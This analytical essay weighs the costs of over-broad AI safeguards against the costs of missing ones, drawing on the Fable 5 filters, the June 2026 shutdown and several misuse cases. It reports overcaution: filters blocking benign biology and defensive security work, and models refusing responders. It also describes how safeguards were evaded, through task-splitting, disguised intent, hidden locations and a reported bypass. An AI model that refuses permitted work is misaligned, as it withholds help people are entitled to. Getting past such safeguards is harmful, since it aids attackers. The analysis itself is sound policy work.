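How much harm the broad filter did depends on which alternative it replaced. If a precise filter had been available, biologists lost the use of a better model for their work. If the only alternative was to delay the release, they lost little beyond the nuisance of interrupted sessions, since they would have been using the older model anyway, and everyone else gained. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model was worth £30 million a month to users outside biology. A two-month delay would have cost them £60 million. This argument weakens once a narrower filter is feasible, because the broad filter then blocks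 work for no benefit, so it justifies starting broad only if the developer does narrow the filter later.

At launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate among biologists could be much higher. If biologists accounted for 20,000 of a million sessions, and the safeguards triggered in 18,000 of those and no others, the overall rate would be only 1.8%, although 90% of biologists' sessions would be affected.

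### Two months later, and after

A US government order took Fable 5 offline for part of the summer. On 7 August, Anthropic reported that a revised filter had cut the model's biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, and clinicians could get more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

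Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber-related interventions per session. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to a rule change that lets people use the model to find software flaws, but still not to write exploits for them. That part of the drop would have happened even if the classifier had become no better at telling attackers from defenders.

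The filters narrowed again in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Combined with the earlier cuts, this would leave biology blocks at 0.15 × 0.6 = 9% of their June level and cyber blocks at 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, but only if all the percentages measured the same thing, which they probably don't. The August announcement applied the 85% to all biology-related fallbacks, but the September one applied it only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research.

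These are all the company's own figures, and they cover only one side of the filter's performance. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the August post doesn't give the number of harmful requests missed. Without that number, an outsider cannot tell a better filter from a looser one. If the old filter missed 1% of harmful requests, a revised filter that misses 1% and one that misses 3% could both produce 85% fewer blocks, but the second would let through three times as many harmful requests. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

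Test scores measure more directly how much the safeguards reduce performance, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different restrictions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a smaller gap on a test of scientific work, where the newer Mythos scored 75.3% and the newer Fable 74.6%. Both results suggest that the loss on typical technical work is modest, but because the tests differ, the smaller gap does not prove that the safeguards now reduce performance less. The loss is much larger for people whose whole job falls in the restricted area.

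### Fewer blocks, similar cost

Cutting blocks by 85% may not reduce their cost by 85%. In the invented month below, the revised filter lets through most of the everyday questions but blocks professional research as often as before, much as Anthropic's August revision did.

| Type of benign request | Requests a month | Blocked before | Blocked after | Value lost per block | Cost before | Cost after |
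|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health and study questions | 9,000,000 | 80% | 10% | £0.10 | £720,000 | £90,000 |
| Professional research | 200,000 | 95% | 95% | £20 | £3,800,000 | £3,800,000 |
| Total | 9,200,000 | 7,390,000 requests | 1,090,000 requests | | £4,520,000 | £3,890,000 |

The number of blocks falls by 85%, but the cost falls by only 14%, because the remaining blocks are the expensive ones. The two percentages would be closer if the assumed costs of £20 and £0.10 were closer. To estimate what its filter costs, a developer therefore needs to know which users are still blocked, as well as how many.

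Anthropic's definition of a false positive also leaves out some harmless requests. It counts a false positive when its classifier blocks something outside the restricted topics. A vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus falls inside those topics, so blocking it counts as the filter working correctly. A tally of the harm from too much defence should still include that block, because the request was harmless and the researcher loses just as much as someone whose block counts as a false positive.

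Trusted access may be the most valuable improvement for such researchers. In the table, a scheme that restored half of the professional requests would save £1.9 million a month, three times as much as the 85% cut. Anthropic has two trusted access schemes. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes cyber safeguards for vetted security teams, and the Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes biology safeguards for vetted scientists.

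These schemes took time to open. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks but could give no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 1 September, 12 weeks after the launch, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in the life sciences programme and that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described both programmes as recently expanded.

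Vetting has its own drawbacks, because applicants have to prove who they are and some will not qualify. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and eases them for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. A student or small laboratory without such an agreement would still face the standard safeguards.

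### The biologists' complaints, and the cost of lost trust

Fable 5's restrictions drew a backlash from AI researchers at launch, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests tripped the filter and that some sessions stopped mid-task. After the August revision, one observer still joked about the model refusing to answer basic biology questions.

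The fullest complaint comes from an anonymous biologist in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist warns that if every new model had the June filter, people could not ask about their own health or undergraduate coursework. Another objection is that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk but publishes little evidence for them, which could lead governments to adopt harsh rules. The biologist argues that because all technology is dual-use, anyone who wants to restrict a new technology should have to show that it is unusually dangerous.

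Anthropic has conceded part of this. It told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time, and the August revision restored most of the health and coursework questions. But it has not conceded that the danger is exaggerated, and says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", including capabilities the person could not find anywhere else.

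Part of the biologist's case also weakens the complaint that the filter harms research. The essay argues that more reasoning will not greatly speed up medicine, because progress depends on slow experiments with living things. If so, the same bottleneck should slow down a weapons maker, which supports a looser filter. But researchers would also lose less by using a weaker model. A critic who says the filter greatly harms medicine has to accept that AI speeds up biology a lot, which makes the danger harder to dismiss.

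The dispute over evidence can also affect how people receive later warnings. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic said it had found cases in which people could have used its systems towards developing biological weapons, and that the claim met some scepticism. Some doubt is healthy when a company reports on its own products, but it becomes harmful when people have heard so many warnings that they ignore a correct one.

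A planner can estimate the cost of lost trust by asking how many fewer people would act on the next warning. Suppose 1,000 hospitals are told to install an urgent software patch. Normally 80% would do so within a week, but after several false alarms only 60% do, which leaves 200 more hospitals exposed. If attackers hit 5% of them, and each attack costs £2 million, the lost trust costs 200 × 0.05 × £2 million = £20 million. These numbers are invented, and in practice the drop would be hard to measure. It would also be hard to tell which alarms were false, since a safeguard that works can make a true warning look mistaken.

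Developers also lose customers. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The developer's lost sales overstate the cost to society, because another AI company gains most of them. Society loses the difference in value between the product customers wanted and the one they switched to.

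### Whom a restriction delays

So far the costs have been set against an assumed benefit, that a restriction at least slows down dangerous people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines that assumption with a mathematical model. In the model, a laboratory has a dual-use AI system and chooses one of four policies:

- keep the system behind its own service, under its control;
- give selected defenders early access, then publish the weights;
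- publish the weights at once, with safeguards that users can remove;
- publish the weights at once, with few restrictions.

Commey divides the people affected by access restrictions into sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders spread over many organisations. A sophisticated adversary may find a substitute with similar capability by stealing the restricted system's weights, copying its abilities, buying access through an intermediary or using a foreign model. Defenders with little money often have none of these options.

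Each group finds a substitute after a random wait. The model describes the wait with a rate, λ, which is the number of times a year that a group would be expected to succeed. A rate of 4 means an average wait of three months, and a rate of 0.5 an average wait of two years. Commey then calculates each group's access, which is the expected time for which it has the capability, with later years counting for less:

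access = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

Here ρ is the discount rate, which sets how quickly later years lose importance. Access rises with λ, so under a restriction adversaries have more access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster. With Commey's illustrative values (λ of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, and ρ of 0.35), adversaries get about 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90, so the restriction gives adversaries an advantage of roughly two months.

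That does not mean the laboratory should publish the weights, because publication also helps people who would never have found a substitute. After one year under the same illustrative rates, 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack the capability, so publication at the start would have helped a larger share of defenders. If adversaries were slow (a rate of 0.2) and defenders fast (1.5), the shares would be 82% and 22%, and publication would mainly help adversaries. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so they would gain nearly the full benefit in either case.

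Anthropic's biology filter restricts a hosted service rather than the release of weights, but the same question applies. The company was worried about well-resourced groups, which are the most likely to find another route. It also says that no other route exists at present. If that is right, the filter would delay these groups, though for how long is uncertain. Commey cites AISI findings from July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If biology were similar, others would match Fable 5's abilities between October 2026 and January 2027. This is a loose guide at best, because the lag between model releases in cyber does not show how long a particular group would need to put a biological capability to use.

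The filter's benefit against less skilled attackers depends on whether the model would have helped them. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI models from 2025 gave novices little measurable help in finishing the core tasks. If Fable 5 also gives them little help, delaying them would prevent little harm. If it helps them more, the filter would be more useful, because it delays novices more than any other group.

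### Defenders left without tools

Restrictions in cybersecurity can take tools away from the people who respond to attacks. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 automatically sent his routine work on incident response, detection and forensics to the weaker model. These tasks are defensive, but they use much of the same material as attacks.

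A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. As Commey recounts, the commercial AI models they tried first refused to help because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, which also kept the sensitive records away from outside AI providers.

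The attacking agents had been running with reduced safeguards, while the defenders faced the ordinary ones. Nobody has reported how much time Hugging Face lost to the refusals, or how often other defenders have the same problem. Commey suggests that important organisations keep a vetted model ready on their own machines, or that providers offer an emergency mode for identified responders, with logging and a later review. Either would reduce the burden on defenders while leaving the filter in place for everyone else.

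### When a head start is worth having

Another way to spare defenders is to let them in first. A defender-first window, in Commey's model, gives selected defenders early access to a system before the public gets it. The window creates a real head start only if they have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is

chance of a head start = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

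where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders win the race, however long it takes. The part in brackets is the chance that one side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's example has a deployment rate of 0.5, an adversary rate of 4 and a one-year window. Defenders finish first with probability 0.5 / 4.5 = 0.111, and one side almost certainly finishes within the year, so the chance of a head start is about 11%. The table adds variations.

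| Average time for defenders to deploy | Average time for adversaries to find a substitute | Window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 2 years | 11% |
| 1 year | 3 months | 1 year | 20% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 21 months | 72% |

Doubling the window in the second row adds almost nothing to the defenders' chance of winning, because the adversaries have usually won by then. Halving the defenders' deployment time nearly doubles that chance. The last row uses the values from Commey's illustrative baseline, which assumes quick defenders and slow adversaries. A laboratory that wants to justify keeping a system from the public therefore needs evidence of how fast defenders install fixes, because it can learn very little from the length of the window alone.

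Commey also compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing the weights with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range of values Commey allowed for each input, so they are not probabilities. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges, it was best in 32.3%, almost as often as publication with safeguards.

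The results depended heavily on the assumptions about benefits and misuse. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% of those with the most. Commey calls the calibration illustrative and lists quantities that nobody has measured, including how long adversaries need to find a substitute and how often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work. Planners can therefore use the model to identify what they need to find out, but it is not a basis for choosing a laboratory's policy.

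### Project Glasswing: flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic gave defenders a head start in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which provided Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of security teams and companies that run critical software. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. On 9 June the participants could move to Mythos 5, while the public got Fable 5 with its cyber abilities blocked. The public could use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws from 1 September, about five months after Glasswing began. Fable 5.2 still blocks requests to write exploits.

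Whether those five months produced a head start depends on how many flaws the participants fixed and how quickly. Anthropic said in June that the models had helped defenders secure critically important software, but it did not say how many flaws were fixed or how long it typically took to install a patch after finding a flaw. Its published figures are mostly about finding flaws. For example, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws in Anthropic's own test.

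The missing deployment time could change the verdict on Glasswing. Suppose adversaries need an average of six months to find a substitute and the window is five months. The formula then gives a 61% chance of a head start if participants take an average of three months to get a fix installed, and a 24% chance if they take a year. Neither deployment time comes from Glasswing.

Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that his team had worked with Anthropic all year to harden the Firefox browser, and that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures. The earlier rounds had apparently removed many of the flaws that older models could find, but left others that a stronger model could. If that pattern is general, defenders need a new head start with each new model, and earlier fixes protect them only against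 attackers using older tools.

Finding flaws faster than people can fix them may even add to the danger. Axios reports that in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Once a flaw is announced, an attacker with a similar model could be ready within the hour, while a hospital may take weeks to install the patch. Giving the software maker early access does not protect the hospital until the hospital updates its computers.

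Governments and developers could collect the missing evidence. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks AI-assisted reports of software flaws and passes them to people who can act on them. According to Commey, the announcement included no repair times either. Anthropic's Claude Security product already tracks whether customers fix the flaws it finds, so Anthropic may be able to measure how long those repairs take. The most useful figures would be the median number of days from discovery to a released patch, and from the patch to its installation on most of the affected machines.

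## Counting the cost of being caught unprepared

If a hospital installs a patch three weeks after attackers learn to exploit the flaw, the attacks it suffers in those weeks are part of the cost of under-preparing. Two other costs are easier to overlook. Until a safeguard is ready, the only way to stop the harm may be to switch off a whole product, which also hurts its legitimate users. Safeguards built in a crisis also tend to be more expensive and less effective.

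cost of being late = harm until the safeguard works + cost of emergency measures + extra cost of building in a hurry

This sum includes only the harm that the safeguard would have prevented. Suppose criminals carry out ten attacks with the help of an AI model, and a filter would have blocked three of them. If the attackers in one of those three would have switched to another company's model and succeeded anyway, the sum includes only the damage from the other two. It also includes any such harm done in the months before anyone noticed the danger.

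### Cyber: frequent attacks, partly repairable

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which hackers used its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

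Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed, but the hackers had time to break in and steal data. They had claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms, and each task looked harmless on its own. Anthropic noticed the campaign only because the activity went on for so long. A filter that checks each request separately would probably have missed it. To detect the campaign earlier, Anthropic would have had to monitor what each account did over many requests. It began developing early-detection systems after the attack.

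The damage is harder to estimate. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish a figure for their losses. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, so it could have attacked some of the same targets without AI, though probably fewer, or with more staff. The AI also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

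Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, about 70 a month at one company. The number covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and it does not show how many did any damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the methods seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, including individuals working alone. In one breach, which Anthropic linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

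Victims can shut out an intruder, reset passwords and replace payment cards, but they cannot take back stolen information. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

Because cyberattacks are frequent, a planner can estimate the expected loss by counting them. As an invented example, say that AI adds 40 successful attacks a month, each costing its victims an average of £500,000, and that a missing safeguard would have prevented 30% of them. The loss is

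40 × £500,000 × 0.3 = £6 million a month, or £36 million over six months.

Any of these inputs could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the planner could correct them within a year or so using insurance claims and police reports. The sum leaves out rare disasters, such as an attack that shuts down a national power grid. Including them would mean guessing at a small probability and a very large loss, which is the main difficulty in estimating the cost of biological misuse.

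### Biology: five cases with no proven intent

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which researchers used its models for work that could support biological weapons.

| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| Grant application for altering the chikungunya virus, with the work planned at a military research institute | The classifier blocked the request. |
| Study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | The classifiers confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help. |
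| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour. The classifier did not block it because the project aimed to weaken the virus. |
| Collection and redesign of venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines | The work went ahead largely unimpeded. |
| Redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | The work went ahead largely unimpeded. The researcher asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. |

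Anthropic says it could not establish that any of these people meant harm. Every project had a plausible medical use, and the suspicious signs, such as the link to a military institute and the vague progress reports, were circumstantial. The users had also hidden their locations, but Anthropic does not offer its models in their countries, so a scientist there with innocent aims would have had to hide their location too.

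Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Someone reading a model's logs has less information about the work than those scientists had.

The cases show that researchers linked to states want the most capable models enough to get round a company's controls, and that a classifier can push such users towards weaker models in the areas it covers. The classifier let the toxin work through by design, because Anthropic built it to stop novices from making known weapons. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

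Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that biological threats aided by Claude are imminent.

We can't tell from any of the cases how much harm the safeguards prevented. To estimate this for the chikungunya application, we would need to know the chance that the research was meant for a weapon, the chance that someone would use the weapon, and how much the blocked help would have contributed. All three are unknown. The block's effect was probably smaller than it looks, because the platform the researchers used to reach Claude began using a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude later helped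 to edit some of its written results. If the project was aimed at a vaccine, the block may have done harm by slowing it.

Past attacks offer little guidance either. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts how a cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in 1984. One local poisoning is a poor basis for estimating the risk of an engineered virus that spreads between people.

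A planner therefore has to choose a probability without data that could confirm it. The table below uses invented figures for the cost of an epidemic (£1 trillion) and for how much a missing safeguard raises the yearly chance of one (first column).

| Added chance of an epidemic each year | Expected loss over six months |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | £50 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | £500 million |
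| 1 in 100 | £5 billion |

The cyber example came to £36 million over the same period. The biology example reaches the same cost if the added chance of an epidemic is about 1 in 14,000 a year, and exceeds it if the chance is higher. Observation won't soon show which domain costs more, because even if the chance were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 99% probability of no such epidemic in the next ten years. On the Forecasting Research Institute's expert estimates, the added chance would be almost 1 in 100 if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

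The expected loss of £500 million is also an average that matches neither possible outcome. With an added chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, six months without the safeguard has a 99.95% chance of costing nothing extra and a 0.05% chance of costing £1 trillion. A planner who goes without the safeguard will almost certainly see no disaster, whether or not the decision was sensible.

Leaving the epidemic out of the sum because its probability is uncertain amounts to setting that probability at zero, which is also a guess, and one that few biosecurity experts would accept. Sceptics can fairly object that multiplying a guessed probability by a huge loss can justify almost any expense, so it is more honest to show the whole range of probabilities and explain why one part of it seems more likely than another.

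### Persuasion: small harms spread over many people

A fraud case shows how persuasion can harm many people without their noticing. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users to keep talking. It also hired real people for video calls to make the apps seem genuine.

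Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the deception nor the payments. Some users told their supposed match about serious illness or acute distress, and the AI stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not estimate how much money the users had lost. Many users may still believe they were talking to a person.

The harm from political persuasion is harder to measure than the harm from fraud, because fraud ends in a payment. The target of a covert campaign may change their mind for many reasons, and the campaign's effect may fade before anyone measures it. People who discover that they were deceived may also start to distrust honest strangers and accurate news, a harm that would not appear in payment records.

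An expected loss for persuasion needs an average harm per person. Imagine that two million people a month talk to a hidden AI persona and lose £5 each on average, that half of this loss would have happened without AI, and that better detection would have stopped 40% of the rest:

2,000,000 × £5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = £2 million a month, or £12 million over six months.

The six-month figure falls to £1.2 million if the average harm is 50p and rises to £120 million if it is £50. Unlike in cyber, waiting will not narrow this range, because people don't report harm they haven't noticed. A campaign that swings a close election would be a different kind of loss, and a planner who wants to include it has to guess at a small probability, as in biology.

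The three domains therefore need different kinds of evidence:

| | Cyber | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often harm occurs | Many times a month | Rarely, perhaps never | All the time, in small amounts |
| What people can repair | Computer systems and accounts, but not the loss of secrets | Very little once an epidemic spreads | Some lost money, but trust only slowly |
| Who notices | Usually the victim | Everyone, though a deliberate release may look natural | Often nobody |
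| Most important unknown | Number of attacks that AI adds | Added chance of an epidemic | Average harm per person |
| Six-month loss in the invented examples | £36 million | £5 million to £5 billion | £1.2 million to £120 million |

### The Fable 5 shutdown

The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 shows how blunt an emergency measure can be. Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials on Thursday that his researchers had got the model to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have withheld. Officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, to help review the problem. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the NSA believed the model's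 guardrails could be removed.

On Friday at 5.21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It immediately barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The National Law Review describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced available).

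On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls four days later, and access to Fable 5 began to resume on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that in exchange Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious use, to search for security risks and to help draw up standards for later models.

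The two sides disagree about whether the shutdown was a reasonable precaution. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Dario Amodei had refused. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of appeals to the company. Someone familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had only 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

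Officials had some reason to act quickly. A credible company had reported a bypass, the NSA supported its concern, and nobody could tell within hours how much the bypass would unlock. If it had been broad, two weeks of testing would have given attackers that long to use it. A group linked to China was also reportedly suspected of having already used the bypass, although the evidence was unclear and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the suspicion. The legal basis was less novel than it seemed, since export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, as Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*.

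Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the directive was disproportionate. The company had seen a narrow bypass that identified a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass, and that applying the same standard to every developer would in effect stop all new releases. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

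Later tests support Anthropic's account of the bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, and every model the company tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. On that evidence, the bypass gave attackers almost no extra help, and closing it prevented almost no harm. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, also said the prompts were designed for defensive work.

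Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and people who opposed the order, so it deserves some caution. It is still unclear whether a narrow bypass was a sign of wider weakness, as the NSA's opinion seems to imply, but by 30 June nobody had found a method that unlocked a broad range of attacks. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. These findings make the shutdown look unnecessary in hindsight, but officials did not have them on 12 June.

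Including Mythos 5 is harder to defend. Its vetted users already worked without many of the cyber safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little they didn't already have. The reported worry about Chinese access might justify restricting Mythos 5, but that was a separate concern, and the public evidence for it was weaker.

A less drastic response would have needed preparation. If Anthropic had already verified the nationality of its business customers' staff, it could have kept the models running for some of them. Officials might also have ordered something milder if they'd had an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says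 the June bypass would score very low on the first.

### Who paid for the shutdown

Nobody has published a figure for the shutdown's cost. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products faced interruptions, and lawyers advised them to trace every tool that might call the banned models and check which foreign employees had access. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. But the model had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it heavily, and most could switch to Claude Opus 4.8.

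The customers' loss is therefore the difference in value between the two models, plus the cost of switching. If Fable 5 was worth £30 million a month more than Opus 4.8 to all its users, 19 days without it cost them £19 million. If 3,000 companies each spent 20 hours of staff time on switching, at £50 an hour, that adds £3 million. On these invented figures, the shutdown was worthwhile only if it prevented more than £22 million of harm. That is plausible if the bypass was broad, but very unlikely if it only let users do what they could already do with weaker models.

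Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June. They argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports. They also argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could do the same things as Fable 5, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). If so, defenders lost little when the government took away Fable 5, which blocked much of their work anyway.

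The loss was probably larger for the vetted security teams that used Mythos 5. They went without it for two weeks or more. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it was still negotiating access for other Mythos partners, including those outside the United States. The damage depends on how many serious flaws the teams would have fixed with Mythos 5 in that time.

Critics also expected longer-term harm. Stamos told Axios that the order had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research", and others feared that developers would remove useful abilities to avoid punishment. Anthropic did not, and from September it let the public use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. If that happens, officials will hear about the next bypass later,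 and the delay will increase the harm it does.

### A filter built in two weeks

Anthropic was already working quickly before the shutdown. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. If 40 people moved for a month, their pay came to £1 million at the £25,000 each assumed earlier. The work they left behind, which could include safeguards for other dangers, may have mattered more than the money.

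After the shutdown, Anthropic had to satisfy the government before it could sell its best model again. In about two weeks it trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. With more time, it might have stopped the technique with fewer mistakes.

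A planner can use the formula for blocked work to estimate the cost of the extra false positives from a filter built in haste. If users send 50 million harmless coding requests a month, the false positive rate rises from 1% to 3%, and each block costs 20p, the added cost is 50,000,000 × 0.02 × £0.20 = £200,000 a month. Anthropic's next large reduction in cyber blocks came two months later, with Fable 5.1. By then the extra blocks would have cost users £400,000.

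On these invented figures, the hurried filter burdened users far less than the shutdown did, but the comparison leaves out how much protection the filter provided. If the reported technique gave attackers almost no uplift, as Anthropic's tests suggest, the filter burdened users to block something that was barely dangerous.

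## Turning the two costs into a decision

A council has to decide whether to grit its roads before it knows the weather, just as a developer has to choose a filter before it knows the crossing date. Gritting on a mild night wastes salt and wages, and leaving the roads bare on an icy night causes accidents. Since the early twentieth century, meteorologists have had a rule for such choices, which uses a probability and two costs. A small extension of the rule gives the date by which a safeguard should be ready.

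### Whether to act

Someone who takes a precaution pays for it whether or not the bad event happens. Someone who does nothing pays only if it happens, so their average loss is the probability of the event multiplied by the damage. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, shows that the cheaper course in the long run is to

act if probability > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided.

The loss avoided is only the damage that the precaution would prevent. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, separate it from the loss the user suffers anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million, the misuse it targets would cost £50 million, and the safeguard would prevent 40% of that loss. The loss avoided is £20 million, so the developer should act if the probability of the misuse is above £1 million divided by £20 million, or 5%.

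At a probability of 10%, acting has an expected cost of £4 million (£1 million for the safeguard plus 10% of the £30 million loss it wouldn't prevent), while doing nothing has an expected cost of £5 million. At 3%, acting costs £1.9 million and doing nothing costs £1.5 million. A planner who forgot that the safeguard prevents only part of the loss would divide its £1 million cost by the full £50 million, get a threshold of 2%, and wrongly buy the safeguard at 3%.

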